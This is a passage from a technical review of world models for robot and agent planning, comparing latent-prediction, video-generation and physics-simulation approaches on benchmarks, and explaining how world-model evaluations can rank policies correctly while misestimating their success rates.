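The single jump eliminates most of the predictions. Suppose the planner tries 300 five-stage plans in each of ten rounds. Ordinary rollouts need about 15,000 predictions, while Fast-JEPA needs about 3,000, plus five calls to the action network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, jumping cut scoring time from 11.2 to 2.3 milliseconds, and success stayed at 96%. The proposal was just as important, since success fell to 68% when the search started from scratch with the same number of candidates.

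The researchers then ran tests in which planning time mattered. In one set, each task had a deadline that included both planning and movement. In another, the goal or the surroundings changed while the planner was working. The table gives average success on four tasks. The INTACT method learns to turn goals directly into actions and can be run with or without a search afterwards.

| Planner | Time per plan | Ordinary tasks | With deadlines | With changes |
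|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 730 ms | 82% | 12% | 2% |
| INTACT with search | 127 ms | 96% | 59% | 35% |
| INTACT | 26 ms | 96% | 75% | 56% |
| Fast-JEPA | 11 ms | 97% | 88% | 74% |

The last three planners perform almost equally on ordinary tasks and differ only when planning time counts. Adding a search to INTACT raised its score slightly when time didn't count and lowered it by 17 points when it did. Speed explains only part of Fast-JEPA's lead. When Zhang and colleagues imposed the same delay on every planner, up to 0.8 seconds, Fast-JEPA still did best on three of the four tasks. They also designed the tests, and stricter or looser deadlines would change the gaps between planners.

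Video models have become much faster too. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, and World Labs announced a real-time version of Atlas in November 2026. But a real-time model generates only one future at normal speed, and a planner needs many. Each of V-JEPA 2's 8,000 candidates covers a quarter of a second, so a real-time video model would take 33 minutes to generate them one after another. Running many copies at once would be faster but would need more hardware. A planner that compares eight good proposals would need only two seconds of video, so better proposals may help video models more than faster generation.

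### Rebuilding real scenes in a physics engine

*Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes a system that trains robot policies in an interactive simulation instead of using a network to predict images at every step. The system came from SceniX, a simulation company that World Labs acquired in July 2026. Engineers record a real task, including the robot, its cameras, the objects and some demonstrations, and the system rebuilds it as a simulation. To check the result, they run the same sequence of actions in the simulation and on the real robot and compare what happens. They can then vary the lighting, clutter, friction and camera position to produce thousands of versions of the task, train a policy on them and run it on the real robot.

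The company reports that policies trained entirely in simulation worked on several kinds of robot, and that the simulations predicted which policies would do better on real hardware and where they would fail. This would be a considerable advantage if it holds up widely, since testing on real robots is slow. However, the company was evaluating its own product, and it describes the results as early.

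The main difficulty is that a scan shows only surfaces. World Labs acknowledges that weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables, packaging and tools bend in ways that simple models can't fully capture. In its taxonomy essay, it adds that generated shapes can look right while intersecting themselves or being the wrong size. Such errors make objects move unrealistically in a physics engine. If the reconstruction makes a kitchen twice its real size, a mug takes 41% longer to fall from the counter. If a mug overlaps its shelf by a few millimetres, the engine may treat the overlap as a violent collision and throw the mug across the room.

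Computation and data are further obstacles. Simulating solid objects, cloth and liquids together takes far more computation than simulating any one of them, and 3D recordings with physical measurements are much rarer than video. A reconstructed scene also covers only what someone has scanned, so it suits a robot that packs boxes at the same bench every day better than one working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

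### Hybrids and fair comparisons

Many recent systems combine these approaches, and the survey by Wang and colleagues finds that the approaches are converging. PERSIST predicts a 3D scene and then generates the image. *PAN* predicts abstract states and learns from observations. Marble produces one version of a scene for viewing and another for a physics engine. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) keeps LeWorldModel's design but adds depth as a training signal, using recordings from a real outdoor robot. The bell-curve term spreads out the latent states without favouring any kind of information, while the depth signal steers them towards representing the scene's physical layout.

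Fu and colleagues used only the policy half of LeWAM on real robots. It succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 39% and 29% for two established policies. This shows that a JEPA can learn usable actions from a modest number of demonstrations, but the experiment didn't test planning.

Few experiments isolate the choice of what to predict. *V-JEPA 2* compared its model with Cosmos using the same robot, search method and graphics card, but the models differed in size and training video, and the search tried a tenth as many candidates with Cosmos. The comparison shows only that one latent model was more practical than one video model in 2025. The colour tests compared latent models only with each other.

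Two studies come closer. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares latent prediction with direct prediction of the input. Latent prediction held up better when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult, as LeCun's argument would lead us to expect. The paper's theory also indicates a tradeoff in the size of the latent state, because a small one can't represent everything and a large one takes more data to learn. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) presents a different model that is also called LeWAM. Visual distractions affected its latent states far less than those of a model trained to reconstruct images.

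The planner can matter as much as the model's output. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) compared planners that started from the same V-JEPA 2 robot model and had the same number of practice episodes on a real arm. The tasks were harder than placing a cup, such as opening a drawer with a cup in the way. The standard planner succeeded in 24 of 120 trials, while one that had used its practice to learn which subgoals it could reach succeeded in 64.

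None of these comparisons includes explicit geometry. A fair test would train models of the same size on the same recordings and vary only whether they predict pixels, latent states or 3D shapes. Each model would then get the same planner and the same time limit for choosing an action. Without that limit, a slow model can win by taking seconds to choose, which is too long for a robot catching a mug.

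## Does a more realistic world model make a better agent?

A generated video can look natural and still show the wrong outcome. If a cupboard door opens only when pulled, and a planner needs to predict what happens when it is pushed, a blurred video in which the door stays shut is more useful than a sharp one in which it opens.

An agent can also plan well without generating images, as MuZero does with a model trained toward value equivalence. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that people anticipate the weight of a cup before they reach for it but rarely picture the movement. Realism is therefore not always necessary, though it may still help, and how much probably depends on what the agent uses the model for.

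### Choosing actions

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether image and video generators help agents that act in simulated environments. The agent repeats three steps:

1. *Proposal.* A base policy suggests several plans, such as different routes through a house.
2. *Simulation.* Software translates each plan into whatever input the generator accepts, which may be a text description, a camera path or a list of actions. The generator then produces the views the agent would see.
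3. *Revision.* Another policy compares the predicted views and chooses or improves a plan. The agent acts on it, observes the result and starts again.

There were four tasks. In *active recognition*, the agent identifies a partly hidden object and can move to get a better view. In *image-goal navigation*, it finds the place shown in a picture. The other two tasks are answering questions about a building after exploring it and controlling a robot arm. The table gives the best result in each group of generators. "Adapted" generators had extra training on recordings of actions and the resulting views.

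| Task and base policy | Base policy alone | Best unadapted generator | Best adapted generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, vision-language model | 50.27% | 64.79% | 62.61% |
| Recognition, simple rules | 39.02% | not reported | 62.98% |
| Navigation, vision-language model | 35.42% | 43.05% | 46.53% |
| Navigation, simple rules | 2.08% | not reported | 22.92% |
| Questions, vision-language model | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
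| Robot arm, vision-language model | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Robot arm, diffusion policy | 24.0% | not reported | 44.7% |

World models helped weak base policies most. In navigation, a world model raised the rule-based agent from 3 successes in 144 attempts to 33, but the vision-language model had 51 without one. Some of the vision-language model's gains are too small to be sure of. For example, two small unadapted generators each raised its navigation successes from 51 to 58 (35.42% to 40.28%).

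The same is true of the robot arm, where the vision-language model succeeded four more times in 200 attempts with the best generator than without one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than how a view changes as the camera moves. Part of the gain in recognition may not come from planning, because the agent also uses the generated views to help identify the hidden object.

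The researchers found that success in recognition had little connection with how good the videos looked, as scored by software trained to match human preferences. Models tended to succeed more often when their generated frames more closely matched what the agent really saw after the same actions. That measure also compares images, so the result suggests that a video needs to look like the actual outcome, and that looking attractive is not enough.

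Training a generator on actions often improved performance more than using a larger generator. In recognition, the 1.5-billion-parameter SVD reached 60.98% accuracy after this training, compared with 58.26% for the unadapted 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. SVD's accuracy rose from 56.80% with 400 training examples to 60.98% with 80,000. Comparing more simulated futures also helped, raising SVD's accuracy from 53.36% to 60.98% as the average number of simulations per episode increased from 3 to 11.

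In navigation, however, adapted SVD only tied with the largest unadapted generator, at 43.05%. The best recognition result came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had no extra training and received its instructions as text. A strong general video model can therefore be useful without adaptation, at least when the task mostly involves changing views.

### Producing training data

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. People rated two commercial generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, highest. But both scored only about 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale for moving the arm along the correct path, while Ctrl-World, a robot world model, scored 0.48.

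We can conclude little about realism itself from this gap, because Ctrl-World received the robot's actions and had trained on the benchmark's recordings, while the researchers trained only models whose training code was available. One of these, a general video generator called CogVideoX, scored 0.35. The commercial models also had the highest scores for following instructions and for plausible contact, although a vision-language model gave those scores.

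The researchers then tested six other models as sources of training data. Each model generated videos of a task, and a second network inferred the actions that would produce the movements. The researchers used the resulting 25 synthetic demonstrations to train π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The table shows how many of its 100 attempts succeeded after training.

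| Source of training data | Adjusting a bottle | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 2% | 5% |
| Real data | 77% | 66% |
| WoW | 45% | 71% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% |

Synthetic data could replace real data for pressing a bell but not for adjusting a bottle. This may be because pressing a bell mostly requires moving the arm to the right place, while adjusting a bottle also requires grasping it.

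Visual quality seems to matter more for training data than for control. Shang and colleagues combined 16 video measures into one score, which had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the value of the training data and 0.360 with success when the models controlled the robot. The benchmark's measure of image clarity alone ranks the six models in nearly the same order as their average success in the table (rank correlation 0.83). A policy that works from camera images may need training images that look like them. But six models are too few to be confident about any of these differences.

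### Testing policies

Testing a policy on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. A world model can replace some of this work if its predicted success rates match the real ones.

The largest comparison is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras, given the robot's planned poses. A policy uses the generated views to choose its next movements, which determine the next views. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

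The researchers compared these results with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. They also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and distractions, then physically built the same scenes. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that handling an unfamiliar object would be hardest and that distractions would matter least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these changes, but the comparison covered only four kinds of change.

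Realistic images of new scenes are especially useful for safety tests. In one generated scene, Choromanski and colleagues told the robot to grab a red block near a person's hand, and its gripper touched the hand. The robot did the same in a physical copy of the scene made from props. They also found that the world model had trouble with small objects in contact, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

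*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.983, between predicted and real success rates for six policies with 90 trials each. However, its model received the actions from the real trials and, as in WorldOracle, these can contain clues to the outcome. The policies also never acted on generated images, so flaws in those images could not affect their actions.

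Most other models in these studies made policies look too successful. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, though each policy had only five real trials per task. Shang and colleagues found the same bias in Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 when they compared them with a simulator. Ctrl-World tracked the differences between five policies well, and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 tracked them less well even though its images were clearer.

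### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

A world model can rank policies correctly while getting every success rate wrong. Suppose a policy really succeeds with probability p. If the model shows a share m of successes as failures, and a share f of failures as successes, then

predicted success rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p.

Suppose three policies have true success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. A world model that turns a quarter of failures into successes, and makes no other mistakes, predicts 55%, 70% and 85%. One whose only mistake is turning 30% of successes into failures predicts 28%, 42% and 56%. Both sets of predictions correlate perfectly with the true rates, because correlation measures only how close the points are to a straight line.

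*DreamTrue* (2026) gives a real example. Its baseline model invented successes after failed grasps, and the line that best fitted its predictions was

predicted success rate = 0.087 + 0.919p.

This is almost exactly what the formula gives if the model shows about 9% of real failures as successes and every real success correctly. The bias is largest for poor policies. The line predicts 27% when the true success rate is 20%, and 82% when it is 80%. After training on counterfactual actions, the average error fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The remaining errors nearly cancelled, leaving an average bias of 0.42 points.

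The ranking is reliable only if m and f are similar for every policy. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and usually fails by missing the mug. The model predicts misses well, so it wrongly predicts success for only 10% of A's failures. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and usually fails because its grip is too loose, and the model wrongly predicts success for half of its failures. The predicted success rates are then 64% for A and 75% for B, which reverses their true order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns of this problem when a new policy reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error in the model.

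The judge can add bias even when the world model is perfect. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested its automatic judge on 500 videos from a simulator, where the true outcomes were known. The judge rejected 8 of 276 successes and accepted 24 of 224 failures, so it overestimated the policies' success rate at 58.4%, when the true rate was 55.2%.

A correct ranking of ten policies is enough to choose which to try on a real robot, but deciding whether the robot drops glasses too often to be used in a kitchen requires an accurate estimate of how often it drops them.

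### Training inside the model: Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, in three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames. A transformer then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and from the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The transformer also learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks.
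3. The researchers freeze the transformer, and the policy practises in its rollouts. Another network estimates the rewards that would come after a rollout ends, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated players.

Some of these choices reduce the bias towards success. In phase 2, half of the training clips show players completing a task. The model learns to imitate players from these clips, but it learns to predict frames only from the other half, which comes from ordinary play. The transformer also can't use the current task when it predicts frames, so giving it the task of getting a diamond doesn't make a diamond appear in the predicted frames.

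The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games and gave it a fixed list of tasks leading to a diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in seven games (0.7%). A policy built from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never found a diamond. An earlier OpenAI agent, which had also learned from 270,000 hours of web video, usually got no further than making sticks.

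The best evidence that the world model helped comes from comparing Dreamer 4 before and after phase 3, when the agent practised inside the model. This practice made the agent more successful and faster, especially at the harder steps. Even before it, a policy that started from the world model's network did better than the one that started from Gemma 3. Learning to predict video therefore seems to have given the policy both useful features and somewhere to practise.

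Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is still a low rate, since experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one. The model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Even so, people playing inside it completed 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 in the best version of Oasis, which often added large structures the player had not built.

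Learning only from recordings is also harder than learning by playing the game. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained with an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds while playing the real game, where it could correct its mistakes. Those agents also had simpler crafting controls.

Hafner and colleagues improved the Fréchet video distance of Dreamer 4's world model from 306 to 57 (lower is better) and raised its speed from 0.8 to 21 frames a second. But they measured both only on generated video and didn't train agents in the weaker versions, so their results don't show how much of Dreamer 4's success came from realism.

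### Results on real robots

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, report some of the strongest results on real robots in 2026. Their two-armed robot sorted bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packed a backpack and closed a box. A video model predicts the result of a short series of actions, and a second network estimates how close each frame is to completing the task. The policy learns from

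advantage = average value of the predicted frames − value of the current frame.

The model can therefore evaluate an action without generating the whole task. Each rollout contains at most two series of actions, which limits drift. All the methods in the table start from π0.5.

| Training method | Sorting bricks | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
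| Adding human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| RECAP, learning from recorded successes and failures | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

RECAP is the most useful comparison because it used the same recordings as RISE, but without practice inside a world model. Yang and colleagues also kept computation similar. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because RISE's video model was also trained on two large robot datasets.

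One of their tests shows why a video score can mislead. In the standard method, each training batch contains many examples of a few tasks, so the model has to learn how different actions change the same scene. A version without this grouping had a slightly better Fréchet video distance (61.22 compared with 66.84), but its frames were less like the real ones and its error in predicting movement was higher (0.68 compared with 0.54). The policy trained in it sorted bricks successfully in 40% of trials, compared with 70% for the standard method. The exact gap is uncertain, since the standard method scored 85% on the same task in the main comparison.

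Other experiments also found that world models that follow actions closely produce better policies. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained policies in two world models, Ctrl-World and WorldSync, with the same starting policy and training budget. The researchers had designed WorldSync to follow actions more closely. On four real tasks, policies trained in it had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher, or three to six more successes in 25 trials. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, 13.7 points above π0.5.

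Agents that practice in a world model still need real data. RISE's success rate at sorting bricks was 5% when real recordings made up 10% of the data in its final training stage, 50% when they made up 60%, and 30% when they made up 90%.

### The case for realism

A policy that takes camera images has to recognise what a world model generates. If the model blurs a mug during a test, the policy may miss it even though it would have grasped the real one, and the test will count this as the policy's failure. A policy that practises on blurred mugs may also learn habits that don't work with real ones. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an argument, made for a method called WMPO, that generating pixels can be an advantage in this kind of training.

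Ma and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that visual scores can identify useful models. They joined 324,000 short rollouts from entries to a public competition into complete attempts at robot tasks. People compared each attempt with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3. Across the entries, this score had an average correlation of 0.78 with measures of visual fidelity, and a correlation of 0.88 with a measure of whether objects keep the same appearance throughout the video.

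This correlation may not contradict *World-in-World*, because the human score partly measures appearance. A correct outcome earns 3 points if the video looks good and 2 if it doesn't, and a wrong outcome earns 1 or 0 in the same way. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the scoring itself. The entries also ranged from good models to ones whose videos became incoherent. Visual quality is a good way to tell a working model from a broken one, but it may be much less useful for telling which of several good-looking models will predict an action's outcome correctly.

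Some visual scores were negatively correlated with the human score. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a model can keep the background stable by generating a motionless video that ignores every action. A vision-language model's ratings of physical contact had a correlation of −0.11, which Ma and colleagues attribute to such models' poor judgement of physics.

A further experiment suggests why good-looking models are often more useful. The researchers trained the same small video generator with different ways of receiving actions. Its score for following the correct path was 0.158 without actions, 0.162 when it received them through attention, and 0.353 when it received pixel-aligned maps of the robot's position and camera angles alongside the image. Unlike WorldOracle's comparison of different models, this was a controlled test, and it supports using pixel-aligned maps.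 The maps also raised the score for keeping objects consistent from 0.56 to 0.86. Better control can therefore improve both appearance and usefulness, so the two can be correlated even if appearance itself doesn't help the agent.

A more realistic model can also be too slow. Yang and colleagues report that Cosmos took more than ten minutes to generate 25 frames from several cameras, while the model they based their work on took less than two seconds. A policy could practise about 300 times as much in the faster model with the same computation.

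### Agents without an explicit world model

An agent without a world model sometimes performs better than one that has one. Shang and colleagues had six world models generate a video of a task and then convert it into robot actions. The best success rates were 20% for adjusting a bottle and 35% for pressing a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for π0.5, which has no world model. π0.5 was the better complete system, but its lead may not have come from lacking a world model, because it had already learned from a large amount of robot data and the other systems didn't use their world models to compare different actions.

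*World-in-World* offers a fairer comparison because it tests the same base policy with and without a world model. Adding a world model improved the vision-language model's results by up to 14.5 percentage points in recognition and 11.1 in navigation, but by only 2 with the robot arm. It also increased the computation for each decision. Using that computation to run a larger vision-language model might have worked just as well, particularly for the robot arm.

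RISE uses the world model only during training, so it doesn't slow the robot down afterwards. But the video model needed about a week of general training on 16 graphics cards, plus three days on 8 cards for each set of task data. An increase from 60% to 95% could easily justify this for a robot that will do the same job thousands of times, but three days of training per task would be too slow for a household robot that gets a new task every day.
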